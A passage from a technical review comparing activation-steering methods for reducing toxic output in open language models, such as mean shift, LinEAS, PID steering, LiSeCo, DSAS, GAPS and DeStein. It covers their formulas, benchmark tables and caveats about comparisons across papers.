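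Mean-and-covariance matching reached lower toxicity than activation addition at both stronger settings, but with higher perplexity. On GPT-2 large, applying mean-and-covariance matching to every state more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text. In the gender experiment on Llama-2-7B, it raised perplexity from 2.28 to 3.53, while activation addition raised it only to 2.36, although both methods made the model prefer words of the target gender in about 90% of cases.

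### A shift that depends on the context

The non-linear map replaces the constant difference vector with one that depends on the current hidden state. It uses the autoencoder mentioned earlier. Training removes information about toxicity from the compressed code and supplies the label separately. To steer, the software reconstructs the state twice, once with the label "non-toxic" and once with the label "toxic", and adds the difference:

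$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[D(e(h),\text{non-toxic}) - D(e(h),\text{toxic})\big].$$

Here, $e$ compresses, $D$ reconstructs and $\beta$ is the strength. The method can therefore penalize a word in one context and not in another, which a constant shift at the last layer cannot do.

Replacing $h$ with its non-toxic reconstruction raised perplexity to 2,807. Reconstructing the state without steering did similar damage, so the cause was the imperfect reconstruction. Taking the difference between two reconstructions cancels much of this error. Replacement became usable with a larger autoencoder, whose code had 2,048 numbers instead of 512, but it still gave higher toxicity (0.050) and much higher perplexity (10.9) than the difference formula at strength 2.

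The experimenters selected the printed examples, which show the intended effect. One prompt describes a man who leaked something he considered "garbage". The unsteered model called him a traitor twice, while the steered model wrote about his responsibility to inform the public. At the gentle setting, the non-linear map lowered toxicity by 0.021 more than mean shift did, but it requires training a network, whereas mean shift requires computing two averages.

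### One middle layer or all layers

The retest intervened only at the last layer. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested shifts at earlier layers of four models, and estimated the shifts from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences. They compared their own method, LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the difference between the class means to the residual stream. They applied CAA at full strength, either at the middle layer or at every layer.

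The models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and 2,546 prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder dataset. A classifier labeled each continuation as toxic or non-toxic. The figures are averages over four repetitions, and perplexity measures how well the steered model itself predicts Wikipedia sentences.

| Model and method | Toxic, RTP | Toxic, TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
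|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, untouched | 3.00% | 23.1% | 13.67 | 61.0% |
| Mean shift, middle layer | 2.86% | 23.3% | 13.69 | 60.5% |
| Mean shift, all layers | 1.15% | 5.8% | 19.30 | 37.7% |
| LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.7% | 14.10 | 60.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, untouched | 4.00% | 13.4% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| Mean shift, middle layer | 4.93% | 14.0% | 14.88 | 51.5% |
| Mean shift, all layers | 0.80% | 2.4% | 23.52 | 26.9% |
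| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.0% | 15.46 | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B, untouched | 4.30% | 18.6% | 8.49 | 48.3% |
| Mean shift, middle layer | 4.72% | 19.1% | 8.73 | 44.8% |
| Mean shift, all layers | 0.07% | 0.3% | over 1,000 | 23.1% |
| LinEAS | 2.30% | 12.1% | 8.38 | 48.1% |
| Qwen-7B, untouched | 3.92% | 25.2% | 10.67 | 74.3% |
| Mean shift, middle layer | 4.00% | 22.3% | 10.66 | 73.5% |
| Mean shift, all layers | 1.20% | 9.3% | 12.83 | 48.6% |
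| LinEAS | 1.88% | 15.4% | 10.83 | 73.6% |

Mean shift had no consistent effect on toxicity when applied at the middle layer. Applied at all layers, it made toxic output rare but severely damaged the models. Gemma and DeepSeek scored close to 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give, and DeepSeek's perplexity passed 1,000. As Rodríguez and colleagues point out, random sentences are not toxic either, so these reductions do not count as successes. LinEAS cut toxic output on RTP by 47% to 82%, and no MMLU score fell by more than one percentage point.

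A single-layer shift may still work with other settings, because the middle-layer baseline that failed used the defaults. Rodríguez and colleagues tuned the strength of a competing method, ITI-C, and the type of layer for both ITI-C and LinEAS, but they left CAA at strength 1. More data did not help the middle-layer shift, so the problem is more likely the strength or the layer. With 1,024 sentences per class, toxicity on RTP was still 2.87% in Qwen-1.5B, 4.23% in Gemma, 4.63% in DeepSeek and 3.88% in Qwen-7B.

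Tuning can matter a lot, as the results for ITI-C show. Like the mean shift, ITI-C adds a constant vector at each layer where it intervenes, but it takes the direction from a linear classifier instead of the class means. With 1,024 sentences per class, it reduced toxic output in Gemma to 0.30% on RTP and 2.7% on TET, compared with 0.95% and 3.5% for LinEAS, and its MMLU score was slightly higher. LinEAS was clearly better on both Qwen models.

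### Why shifting every layer can go too far

The residual stream carries a shift forward, so shifts at different layers add up. Suppose that the difference between the class means is the same vector $d$ at every layer and that each layer passes on what it receives. A single shift by $d$ at the first layer would then bring the toxic mean to the non-toxic mean at every later layer. A developer who measures the difference in the untouched model and adds it at each of $L$ layers shifts the final state by

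$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d = L\,d .$$

If the shifts simply added up, applying them at all 28 layers of Qwen-7B would move the hidden state 28 times too far. Each layer transforms its input, so the excess is not exactly 28-fold, but this accumulation explains why a strength of 1 can be too weak at one layer and far too strong when applied at all of them.

Sampling error also causes some of the damage, because each layer's shift adds its own random sideways error. Using 1,024 sentences per class instead of 32 makes each error about 5.7 times smaller. The larger sample raised the MMLU score with all-layer mean shift from 48.6% to 68.6% in Qwen-7B, from 37.7% to 53.4% in Qwen-1.5B and from 26.9% to 46.4% in Gemma, but DeepSeek stayed near the level of guessing even then. With the larger sample, the all-layer shift in Qwen-7B left 2.00% of continuations toxic on RTP and 11.2% on TET, while LinEAS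 left 1.52% and 13.9% and preserved more of the MMLU score.

### Training the maps together

LinEAS avoids the accumulation by fitting the maps for all layers at the same time. Each map multiplies every coordinate of the state by one number and adds another. During training, the toxic sentences pass through the model with the maps in place, and the non-toxic sentences pass through the untouched model. For each coordinate at each layer, the software sorts both sets of values and compares them in order. It then adjusts the maps by gradient descent to reduce

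$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde u^{(\ell)}_{ij}-\tilde v^{(\ell)}_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $\tilde u^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ among the steered toxic sentences, and $\tilde v^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ is the corresponding value among the non-toxic ones. If the first map already moves the states far enough, further shifts at later layers would increase this sum, so training keeps them small.

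The maps for Qwen-7B contain about 200,000 numbers, compared with 3,600 for a mean shift at one layer. Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS in 564 seconds, whereas averaging takes a few seconds. They also fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning for 5,940 seconds, using the test classifier as the reward. Despite that advantage, fine-tuning did not beat LinEAS on RTP for the two smaller models. It did better on TET for all four models, reducing toxic output to 6.6% in Qwen-7B.

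Rodríguez and colleagues added a penalty for each coordinate that LinEAS modifies. In Qwen-7B, this left about 99% of the coordinates unchanged and gave the same reduction in toxicity as without the penalty, with slightly better perplexity and MMLU scores. Instructing the model did not work as an alternative to steering. Placing "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before the prompt raised Qwen-7B's toxic output on RTP from 3.9% to 6.8%.

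LinEAS differs from mean shift by rescaling coordinates and by fitting its changes across layers jointly. Results from an earlier method suggest that the joint fitting matters more.

### Taking the layers in turn

Linear-AcT, Rodríguez and colleagues' earlier method, coordinates the layers without gradient descent. It calculates the map for the first layer, then runs the sentences through the model again with that map in place before calculating the map for the second layer. Each map corrects only the difference that the previous maps left.

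Like LinEAS, Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate so that the distribution of toxic values resembles the non-toxic one. It sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares. Suppose a coordinate has the values 1, 3 and 8 in three toxic sentences and 0, 1 and 2 in three non-toxic ones. Linear-AcT maps the toxic values to about 0.2, 0.7 and 2.1. Mean shift subtracts 3 from each, giving −2, 0 and 5, which have the same average as the non-toxic values but a much wider spread.

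Rodríguez and colleagues also tested Mean-AcT, which works through the layers one at a time and only applies a mean shift to the values. When used to reduce toxicity, both methods change a coordinate only if its value lies within the range found in the toxic examples, because the map is unreliable outside that range.

Mean-AcT did about as well as Linear-AcT. In Gemma2-2B, toxic output on RTP fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT and to 0.56% with Linear-AcT. In Llama3-8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.38% with Mean-AcT and to 1.35% with Linear-AcT. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.23 in Gemma with Mean-AcT, compared with 0.81 with Linear-AcT, and by 0.49 in Llama with either method. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Rodríguez and colleagues found in Gemma that the distributions of toxic and non-toxic hidden states differ in spread, but correcting the spread, as Linear-AcT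 does, did not make the output noticeably less toxic.

Rescaling helped somewhat on other tasks. Models answered slightly more TruthfulQA questions correctly with Linear-AcT than with Mean-AcT (26.0% against 25.1% for Gemma). When the aim was to make Gemma write about a subject such as football, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1 and Mean-AcT at about 2.5. Rescaling may therefore make a good strength easier to find, even where it does not improve the best result.

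This comparison is fairer to mean shift than the one with LinEAS. Rodríguez and colleagues varied the strength of every method with adjustable strength and tried several types of layer. They reported the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by less than 1. They used the same toxicity measure to choose settings and report results, so all the results may be a little optimistic.

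They also tested activation addition with a vector from a single pair of prompts, which hardly reduced toxicity. With this vector, 3.96% of Gemma's continuations and 5.57% of Llama's were toxic. Activation addition had a strong effect in the Qwen2.5-7B retest, which is another sign that the retest used more than one pair.

### Correcting what earlier shifts leave behind

Even a full shift at every layer leaves an error, because each layer can create a new difference between toxic and non-toxic states. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe this with control theory, the mathematics behind devices such as thermostats. They treat the layers as successive moments in time. If $e_k$ is the difference between the class means at layer $k$ and $u_k$ is the shift applied there, the difference at the next layer is approximately

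$$e_{k+1} = A_k\,(e_k-u_k)+w_k .$$

The matrix $A_k$ describes how the layer transforms a small difference, and the disturbance $w_k$ includes any difference the layer adds. A full mean shift sets $u_k=e_k$, which removes the first term but leaves $w_k$. In control theory, mean shift is a proportional controller because its correction is proportional to the current error.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) steering adds two terms:

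$$u_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}e_j + K_d\,(e_k-e_{k-1}).$$

The integral term, which is the sum of past errors, grows as long as an error persists, so it can provide a push even when the current error is small. Consider a one-dimensional example with $A_k=1$ and $w_k=1$ at every layer. With $K_p=0.5$ alone, the error settles at 2, because each shift halves it and each layer adds 1. Adding $K_i=0.1$ makes the error settle at 0. The past errors then sum to 10, which gives a push of 1 and cancels the 1 that each layer adds.

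The integral term can push too far because its sum of past errors is still large when the error first reaches zero. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by reacting to the change in the error from one layer to the next. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under conditions that keep the system stable, the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that a shift can affect. The proof concerns the difference between average states rather than toxic words. A model may also have too few layers for the error to settle.

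Nguyen and colleagues tested PID steering on the same two models as Linear-AcT, again with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The percentages of toxic output in the table are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Mean-AcT, layers estimated separately | 1.12% | 14.53 | 51.7% | 1.78% | 9.36 | 64.4% |
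| Mean-AcT, layers in turn | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8% | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| Linear-AcT, layers in turn | 1.00% | 14.98 | 51.5% | 1.68% | 9.48 | 64.5% |
| PID steering | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3% | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Adjusting the layers one at a time reduced the toxic output that remained with Mean-AcT by 39% in Gemma and 32% in Llama. Linear-AcT, which also rescales the coordinates, again brought no benefit and was slightly worse than Mean-AcT in both models.

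PID steering gave the lowest toxicity in the table, but the evidence for this advantage is stronger in Llama than in Gemma. In Gemma, the difference from Mean-AcT is about two toxic continuations in 1,000, and results varied by about that much between runs. Perplexity also rose by 1.24, above the limit of 1 that Rodríguez and colleagues set for choosing strengths, so stronger steering may explain the gain. In Llama, PID steering reduced toxicity by a further 40% and had lower perplexity than Mean-AcT with the layers in turn.

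Nguyen and colleagues varied the three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, in Gemma and compared the settings using the same toxicity measures that they report. Their figures for activation addition and ITI-C are identical to those from the Linear-AcT experiments, so they apparently took them from the earlier paper. They describe an eightfold reduction under both the toxicity classifier and a language model judge, but only the classifier results support this. Under the language model judge, toxic output fell from 13.4% to 2.9% in Gemma (a factor of 4.6) and from 15.0% to 4.4% in Llama (a factor of 3.4).

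### Several centroids or a plan for all layers

CHaRS replaces the single mean of each class with several centroids, so the shift can differ between, for example, threats and casual swearing. Its reported toxicity is up to 43% lower than Linear-AcT's. Since Mean-AcT matched or beat Linear-AcT in the experiments above, comparing CHaRS with Mean-AcT would be a harder test.

A-LQR plans the shifts across layers in advance using a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard technique in control theory that balances the remaining error against the size of the corrections. It reportedly reduces toxic outputs by a factor of about 30 to over 50 compared with the base model. Such large ratios can depend on very few texts. If a base model wrote 40 toxic continuations for 1,000 prompts, one remaining toxic continuation would mean a 40-fold reduction, and two a 20-fold one.

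### Comparing results from different papers

These results do not form a ranking, because the experiments differ in nearly everything that affects the figures.

| Experiment | Models | Layers | Toxicity figure | Choice of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B retest | 7 billion parameters | Last only | Detoxify score | Similar topicality for every method |
| LinEAS | 1.5 to 7 billion | Middle or all for mean shift, many for LinEAS | Share of toxic continuations | Full strength for mean shift |
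| Linear-AcT | 2 and 8 billion | Many | Share of toxic continuations | Lowest toxicity within a perplexity limit |
| PID steering | 2 and 8 billion | Many | Share of toxic continuations | Sweep over the PID gains |

The same method can produce very different results even on the same model and prompt dataset. For CAA in Gemma2-2B, Nguyen and colleagues report 1.20% toxic output and an MMLU score of 51.7%. In the LinEAS experiments, CAA left 4.93% of continuations toxic when applied at the middle layer. When applied at all layers, it left 0.80% toxic but lowered the MMLU score to 26.9%. Linear-AcT's result in Gemma was 0.56% in the original experiments, 1.00% in the PID steering experiments and 1.60% in the LinEAS experiments, which used only 32 sentences per class. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods within one experiment, so comparing methods across experiments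 can be misleading. For example, Rodríguez and colleagues measured 0.54% for Mean-AcT and Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar 0.51% for PID steering, but PID steering was ahead in the only experiment that included both.

The four toxicity comparisons used models with public weights, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters, and had them continue unfinished text. None tested a deployed system. Users of a commercial chatbot mostly write questions and instructions, and its developer has usually trained it to avoid abusive text and may also filter its output. The percentages above therefore do not show how much mean shift would reduce toxic text from such a chatbot.

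## Tests of where and when to intervene

With mean shift, a developer has to choose which hidden states to move, how far to move them and where in the model to do it. In GPT-2 large, shifting every state reduced toxicity more than shifting only those closer to the toxic mean, but it also made the model worse at predicting harmless text. Later methods adjust the shift for each state to ease this trade-off. They usually reduce toxicity more for a similar loss in prediction quality, but the size of the improvement and the best place to apply the shift vary a lot between models.

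### The smallest move that is enough

LiSeCo (linear semantic control; Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) calculates a separate shift for every hidden state. Its procedure has five steps.

1. Score about 24,000 Jigsaw comments with a toxicity classifier.
2. At each layer, train a linear probe to predict the score from the hidden state $x$ of a comment's last token. The probe multiplies the state by a weight vector $w$ and converts the result into a probability, $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
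3. Choose the highest probability of toxicity, $p$, that a state may have. The states at or below this limit form the allowed region.
4. While the model writes, apply the probe to the newest token's state at each chosen layer. If the probability is at most $p$, leave the state alone.
5. If it is higher, add

$$\theta=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

This is the shortest move into the allowed region. A state is at the limit when $w\cdot x$ equals $c=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the move must satisfy $w\cdot\theta=c-w\cdot x$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any such move has length at least $|c-w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, and only a move parallel to $w$ is that short.

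Mean shift moves a borderline toxic state the same distance as a strongly toxic one. For example, suppose $w$ has length 2 and the limit is 10%. The table compares LiSeCo with a mean shift that moves every state by 2 in the direction opposite to $w$.

| Probability before | Length of LiSeCo move | Probability after LiSeCo | Probability after mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.5% |
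| 50% | 1.10 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 3.40 | 10% | 64% |

The mean shift moves the first three states much further than necessary and the last one not far enough. LiSeCo also avoids the jump that the nearest-mean test creates at its boundary, because its move shrinks to zero as a state approaches the limit. However, LiSeCo gives every state that starts above the limit the same probe score, which removes any useful differences between those states along that direction, while mean shift preserves them.

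LiSeCo also keeps shifts at successive layers from accumulating, because it calculates each shift from the hidden state already changed by earlier ones. A later layer therefore adds only the shift still needed. Cheng and Amo Alonso minimise the shift at each layer separately because finding the best combination for all layers would require gradient calculations at every step.

LiSeCo was tested on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, with 160 to 186 harmless ten-word prompts per model. Without intervention, each model had continued half of its prompts with toxic text. LiSeCo was competitive with Linear-AcT, activation addition and prompting at reducing toxicity, and perplexity stayed close to that of the unmodified model. The best results came from limiting the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to 0.5%, a limit so strict that LiSeCo also shifts states the probe rates as 99% likely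 to be harmless.

LiSeCo's mathematical guarantee covers only the probe's score. After the intervention, the scores fell within the chosen range, but some continuations were still toxic even at the strictest limits. The probes detected toxicity with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers and negative sentiment with a little over 80%, yet LiSeCo could vary sentiment over a wider range than toxicity. A direction that is good for detecting a property may therefore be less effective for controlling it. LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property.

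Cheng and Amo Alonso show their toxicity results only in graphs, but *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar method, MERA, which moves each state in proportion to its distance from a probe's boundary. On the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity prompts, MERA left 13.2%, 4.6% and 15.3% of continuations toxic in three models. ITI, which moves all states by the same amount along a probe's direction, left 16.5%, 7.0% and 18.8%, with nearly the same perplexity and MMLU scores. This suggests that adjusting the size of the move helps, but an ordinary mean shift of constant size left 13.7%, 4.5% and 14.2%, about as little as MERA, with slightly higher perplexity. The benefit of a variable size is therefore less certain for a developer who already uses the difference between the class means.

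### Switching the shift on and off

CAST (conditional activation steering) adds a steering vector only when the hidden state meets a condition. It computes the cosine similarity (a measure of the angle) between the hidden state and a stored direction that represents the condition, here toxic text, and steers if the result is on the right side of a threshold. In the version that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested, meeting the condition once switches steering on for the whole continuation.

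The researchers searched the first half of each model for the layers and threshold that best detected toxic text, then steered at layers 15 to 23. The search took 30 minutes to an hour and did not find a reliable signal. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, were 70% to 73%. On a set split evenly between toxic and harmless texts, labelling every text toxic would score 67%.

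Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first released in December 2025, replaces the switch with a dimmer. At each layer, a logistic classifier estimates the probability $g(h)$ that a state comes from toxic text. Combined with a mean shift, the method computes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,d .$$

At strength 2, a state with a 95% probability of being toxic moves by 1.9 times the difference vector, while one with a 5% probability moves by 0.1 times the vector. The classifier is trained on the average state of each of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, because the individual tokens have no labels. During generation, it scores each token separately. The same formula works with LinEAS or ITI in place of mean shift.

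The comparison used the intervention strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3% of its original value.

| Model and method | Toxic, TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untouched | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% |
| Mean shift | 13.7% | 14.27 | 60.0% |
| Mean shift with DSAS | 8.6% | 14.16 | 59.8% |
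| CAST | 11.5% | 14.28 | 59.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, untouched | 18.5% | 14.81 | 53.1% |
| Mean shift | 4.5% | 15.52 | 51.8% |
| Mean shift with DSAS | 3.5% | 14.78 | 51.8% |
| CAST | 14.1% | 14.83 | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untouched | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| Mean shift | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| Mean shift with DSAS | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 11.12 | 74.3% |

DSAS reduced the toxic output that remained after mean shift by 23% to 37%, with slightly lower perplexity in all three models. CAST beat the ungated mean shift in both Qwen models but did much worse in Gemma, where its test rarely switched steering on. Raising the steering strength cannot fix this, since it has no effect when steering is off. In Qwen2.5-7B, CAST left the MMLU score unchanged. An MMLU answer takes only one token, so a test that correctly classifies the question as harmless avoids all damage. CAST also steers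 at different places from DSAS, so these comparisons are between complete methods.

Further tests support the idea that DSAS concentrates the shift on toxic text. The classifiers were right 76% to 80% of the time on 600 new comments. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested them on 2,000 posts in which human readers had marked the toxic passages. Within a toxic post, a token inside a marked passage received a higher score than one outside it in 70% to 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the method locates abuse only roughly. If the classifier learns nothing useful, it gives every state a probability near one half, and DSAS becomes a general shift at half strength. Generation with DSAS was 2% to 6% slower than with a plain mean shift.

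### Gates on single dimensions

Even when a state calls for steering, some of its dimensions may carry no information about toxicity or may already have harmless values. GAPS, published in September 2026, leaves such dimensions alone. In this method, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, multiply each entry of the difference vector by 1 or 0:

$$h'_j = h_j + \alpha\,g(h)\,m_j\,r_j(h_j)\,d_j .$$

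Here, $g(h)$ is the signal from CAST or DSAS, and $m_j$ and $r_j$ are two further gates for dimension $j$.

The first gate, $m_j$, is fixed before generation. It equals 1 if the dimension separates toxic from non-toxic examples reliably. The measure is the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one, which is 0.5 for an uninformative dimension. Fereidouni and colleagues require a deviation from 0.5 of more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance,

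$$7\sqrt{\frac{n_t+n_n+1}{12\,n_t\,n_n}} .$$

With their 5,000 examples per class, this is about 0.04. A dimension with a probability of 0.55 passes, so the gate requires strong evidence of a difference but not a large one.

The second gate, $r_j$, allows a shift only if the dimension's current value is more likely to be toxic than non-toxic, judged by two normal distributions fitted to that dimension's toxic and non-toxic values. The gate compares the value's likelihood under each distribution. In the earlier one-dimensional example (toxic mean 4 and standard deviation 2, non-toxic mean 1 and standard deviation 1), a value of 2 does not change, while a value of 3 moves to 0. A value of −3 is also more likely under the toxic distribution, because that distribution is wider, so the shift moves it to −6, farther from both means. Such values are very rare in this example, but the difference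 in spread matters more in dimensions whose means are close together.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. Each model wrote 10 continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with a mean shift applied at layer 15. The researchers used the same limits on damage as in the DSAS comparison but scored MMLU by the average probability of the correct option, which is more sensitive than accuracy to small changes.

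| Method | Gemma-3 4B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU probability | Qwen-3 1.7B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 | 3.56% | 14.00 | 0.550 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 | 2.12% | 14.02 | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

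The largest gain was in Gemma, where adding GAPS to DSAS reduced the number of toxic continuations from 176 to 24 out of 5,000. Part of the gain came from using more of the permitted increase in perplexity. With only the second gate, which checks the current value, toxicity was 1.26% and perplexity was 15.29, lower than with DSAS alone, so most of the improvement comes from that check. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the multiplier of seven on this Gemma test, but the choice had little influence, since multipliers from 5 to 9 all gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%.

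Extra gates did not always help. In Qwen, CAST, DSAS and GAPS all did about as well on MMLU as a mean shift without a gate over most of the range of toxicity. They differed only at high strengths, where GAPS's score fell less. Adding the first gate to the second also raised Qwen's toxicity from 1.86% to 2.32% when combined with DSAS. In both models, perplexity at a given level of toxicity improved more consistently than MMLU did.

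### Parts of a layer

Within a layer, the developer can apply the shift to the output of the attention or feedforward step before it joins the residual stream, or to the stream afterwards. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues computed the difference between the class means at each of four places and added it there at full strength, without a gate.

| Place of the mean shift | Qwen2.5-1.5B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
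|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% | 18.5% | 14.81 | 53.1% |
| Attention output | 12.1% | 14.26 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 15.07 | 52.3% |
| Residual stream after attention | 27.1% | 15.37 | 57.2% | 7.0% | 15.16 | 52.2% |
| Feedforward output | 0% | over 100 | under 25% | 7.7% | 17.91 | 51.9% |
| Residual stream after feedforward | 6.6% | 17.24 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 15.41 | 51.9% |

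Only shifting the attention output worked reasonably well in both models. Shifting the residual stream after the attention step made Qwen slightly more toxic but cut Gemma's toxic output by more than half. Shifting the feedforward output destroyed Qwen's ability to write, and DSAS did not prevent this. DSAS did help when the shift came after the feedforward step, lowering Qwen's perplexity from 17.24 to 14.38 and raising its MMLU score from 55.6% to 59.7%, with toxicity almost unchanged.

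The structure of the residual stream offers one explanation for the good results with attention outputs. The difference between the class means after $L$ layers is the sum of the differences in everything added so far:

$$d^{(L)} = d_e+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(d_a^{(k)}+d_f^{(k)}\right),$$

where $d_e$ is the difference in the initial vectors, and $d_a^{(k)}$ and $d_f^{(k)}$ are the differences in the outputs of layer $k$. Shifting every attention output by its own difference directly adds the sum of the $d_a^{(k)}$, which is one part of the total. Shifts of the stream itself accumulate, as described earlier. This reasoning would apply equally to feedforward outputs, though, so it does not explain why shifting them was so harmful in Qwen.

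*DeStein* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shifts the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. It leaves the feedforward steps unchanged because earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's knowledge.

Li and colleagues' method, DeStein, also uses more closely matched examples than the Jigsaw comments. GPT-2 large generates 10,000 texts without a prompt. Li and colleagues select the 500 most toxic and have GPT-4 rewrite each one politely while keeping its meaning. They keep the pairs whose two versions have similar probabilities, and add a short toxic or non-toxic cue to each version. Because both versions cover the same subject, differences in topic largely cancel in the difference vector. Twenty pairs are enough for GPT-2 large, and 40 for larger models.

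A probe for each head measures how accurately the head's output distinguishes toxic from non-toxic texts. If this accuracy is $q$ and $z$ is the head's difference vector, its output $a$ becomes

$$a' = a+(1+q)\,\alpha\,z .$$

The weighting is mild. A head whose probe only guesses, with $q=0.5$, still receives three quarters of the multiple that a perfect head receives.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
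|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.557 to 0.203 | 27.3 to 37.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.539 to 0.296 | 17.7 to 29.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.622 to 0.437 | 16.1 to 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | 0.506 to 0.291 | 14.0 to 17.7 |

DeStein, a method based on mean differences, reduced expected maximum toxicity by 64% on GPT-2 large. It beat DExperts, the strongest competitor in the earlier GPT-2 comparison, which reached 0.270 in the same test with a perplexity of 74.4. Generation with DeStein took 14% longer than with the unmodified model. The reduction looks far greater than the 15% from selective mean shift at the last layer, but the prompts were different, and DeStein also changes the examples, the strength of the shift and the number of places where it is applied. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using attention heads. DeStein was less effective on the larger models, and it doubled perplexity in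 OPT-6.7B.

### Hidden-state length and steering strength

Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the existing sum, a state would have length 2 after 4 layers and length 5 after 25. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, and some partly cancel the existing sum, so the growth is less regular.

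The length of a hidden state matters because the model normalises the state before processing it further. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 20 turns the state by about 14 degrees, but adding it the same way to a state of length 100 turns that state by only about 3 degrees. A fixed vector therefore has to be multiplied by a larger number in later layers, where states are longer, to turn them by the same angle.

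Computing the difference vector at the layer being shifted partly solves this problem. If the hidden states and the difference between the class means grow at the same rate, a strength of 1 turns the states by the same angle at every depth. But they may grow at different rates, since toxicity may be more prominent in some layers than in others. Strengths from different studies are also hard to compare unless the studies report the length of the shift relative to the length of the state. LiSeCo automatically adapts its shift to the scale of the states. If all states in a layer were twice as long and the probe's weights half as large, the probe's probabilities would stay the same and the calculated shift would be twice as long.

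Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found with LinEAS in Gemma-2-2B that gating also changes how strong the shift should be. They compared tokens to which the classifiers assigned a toxicity probability above 75% with tokens assigned one below 25%. On average across layers, the means of these two groups were 2.84 times as far apart as the class means computed from sentence averages. The researchers conclude that a gated shift should be about 2.84 times as strong. This figure is probably too high for a typical toxic token, because selecting tokens with extreme scores pushes the two groups apart.

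### Early, middle and late layers

The most direct comparison of layers in these studies tested control of language rather than toxicity. Cheng and Amo Alonso used LiSeCo to make models write Spanish after English and Spanish prompts. When they steered one middle layer, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.78 in Llama, 0.57 in Mistral and 0.46 in Gemma. Half the prompts were already in Spanish, so steering seems to have had almost no effect in Gemma. Steering only the first or last layer gave between 0.40 and 0.47 in all three models.

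Steering several layers worked much better. Steering every layer from the eighth onward gave a probability of 0.99 in Llama and Mistral and 0.92 in Gemma. Including the first layers barely changed the probability but raised perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5 in Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 in Mistral, while Gemma's stayed near 10. Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend steering roughly the last two thirds of the layers and avoiding the first few, where the model may still be processing the input's meaning.

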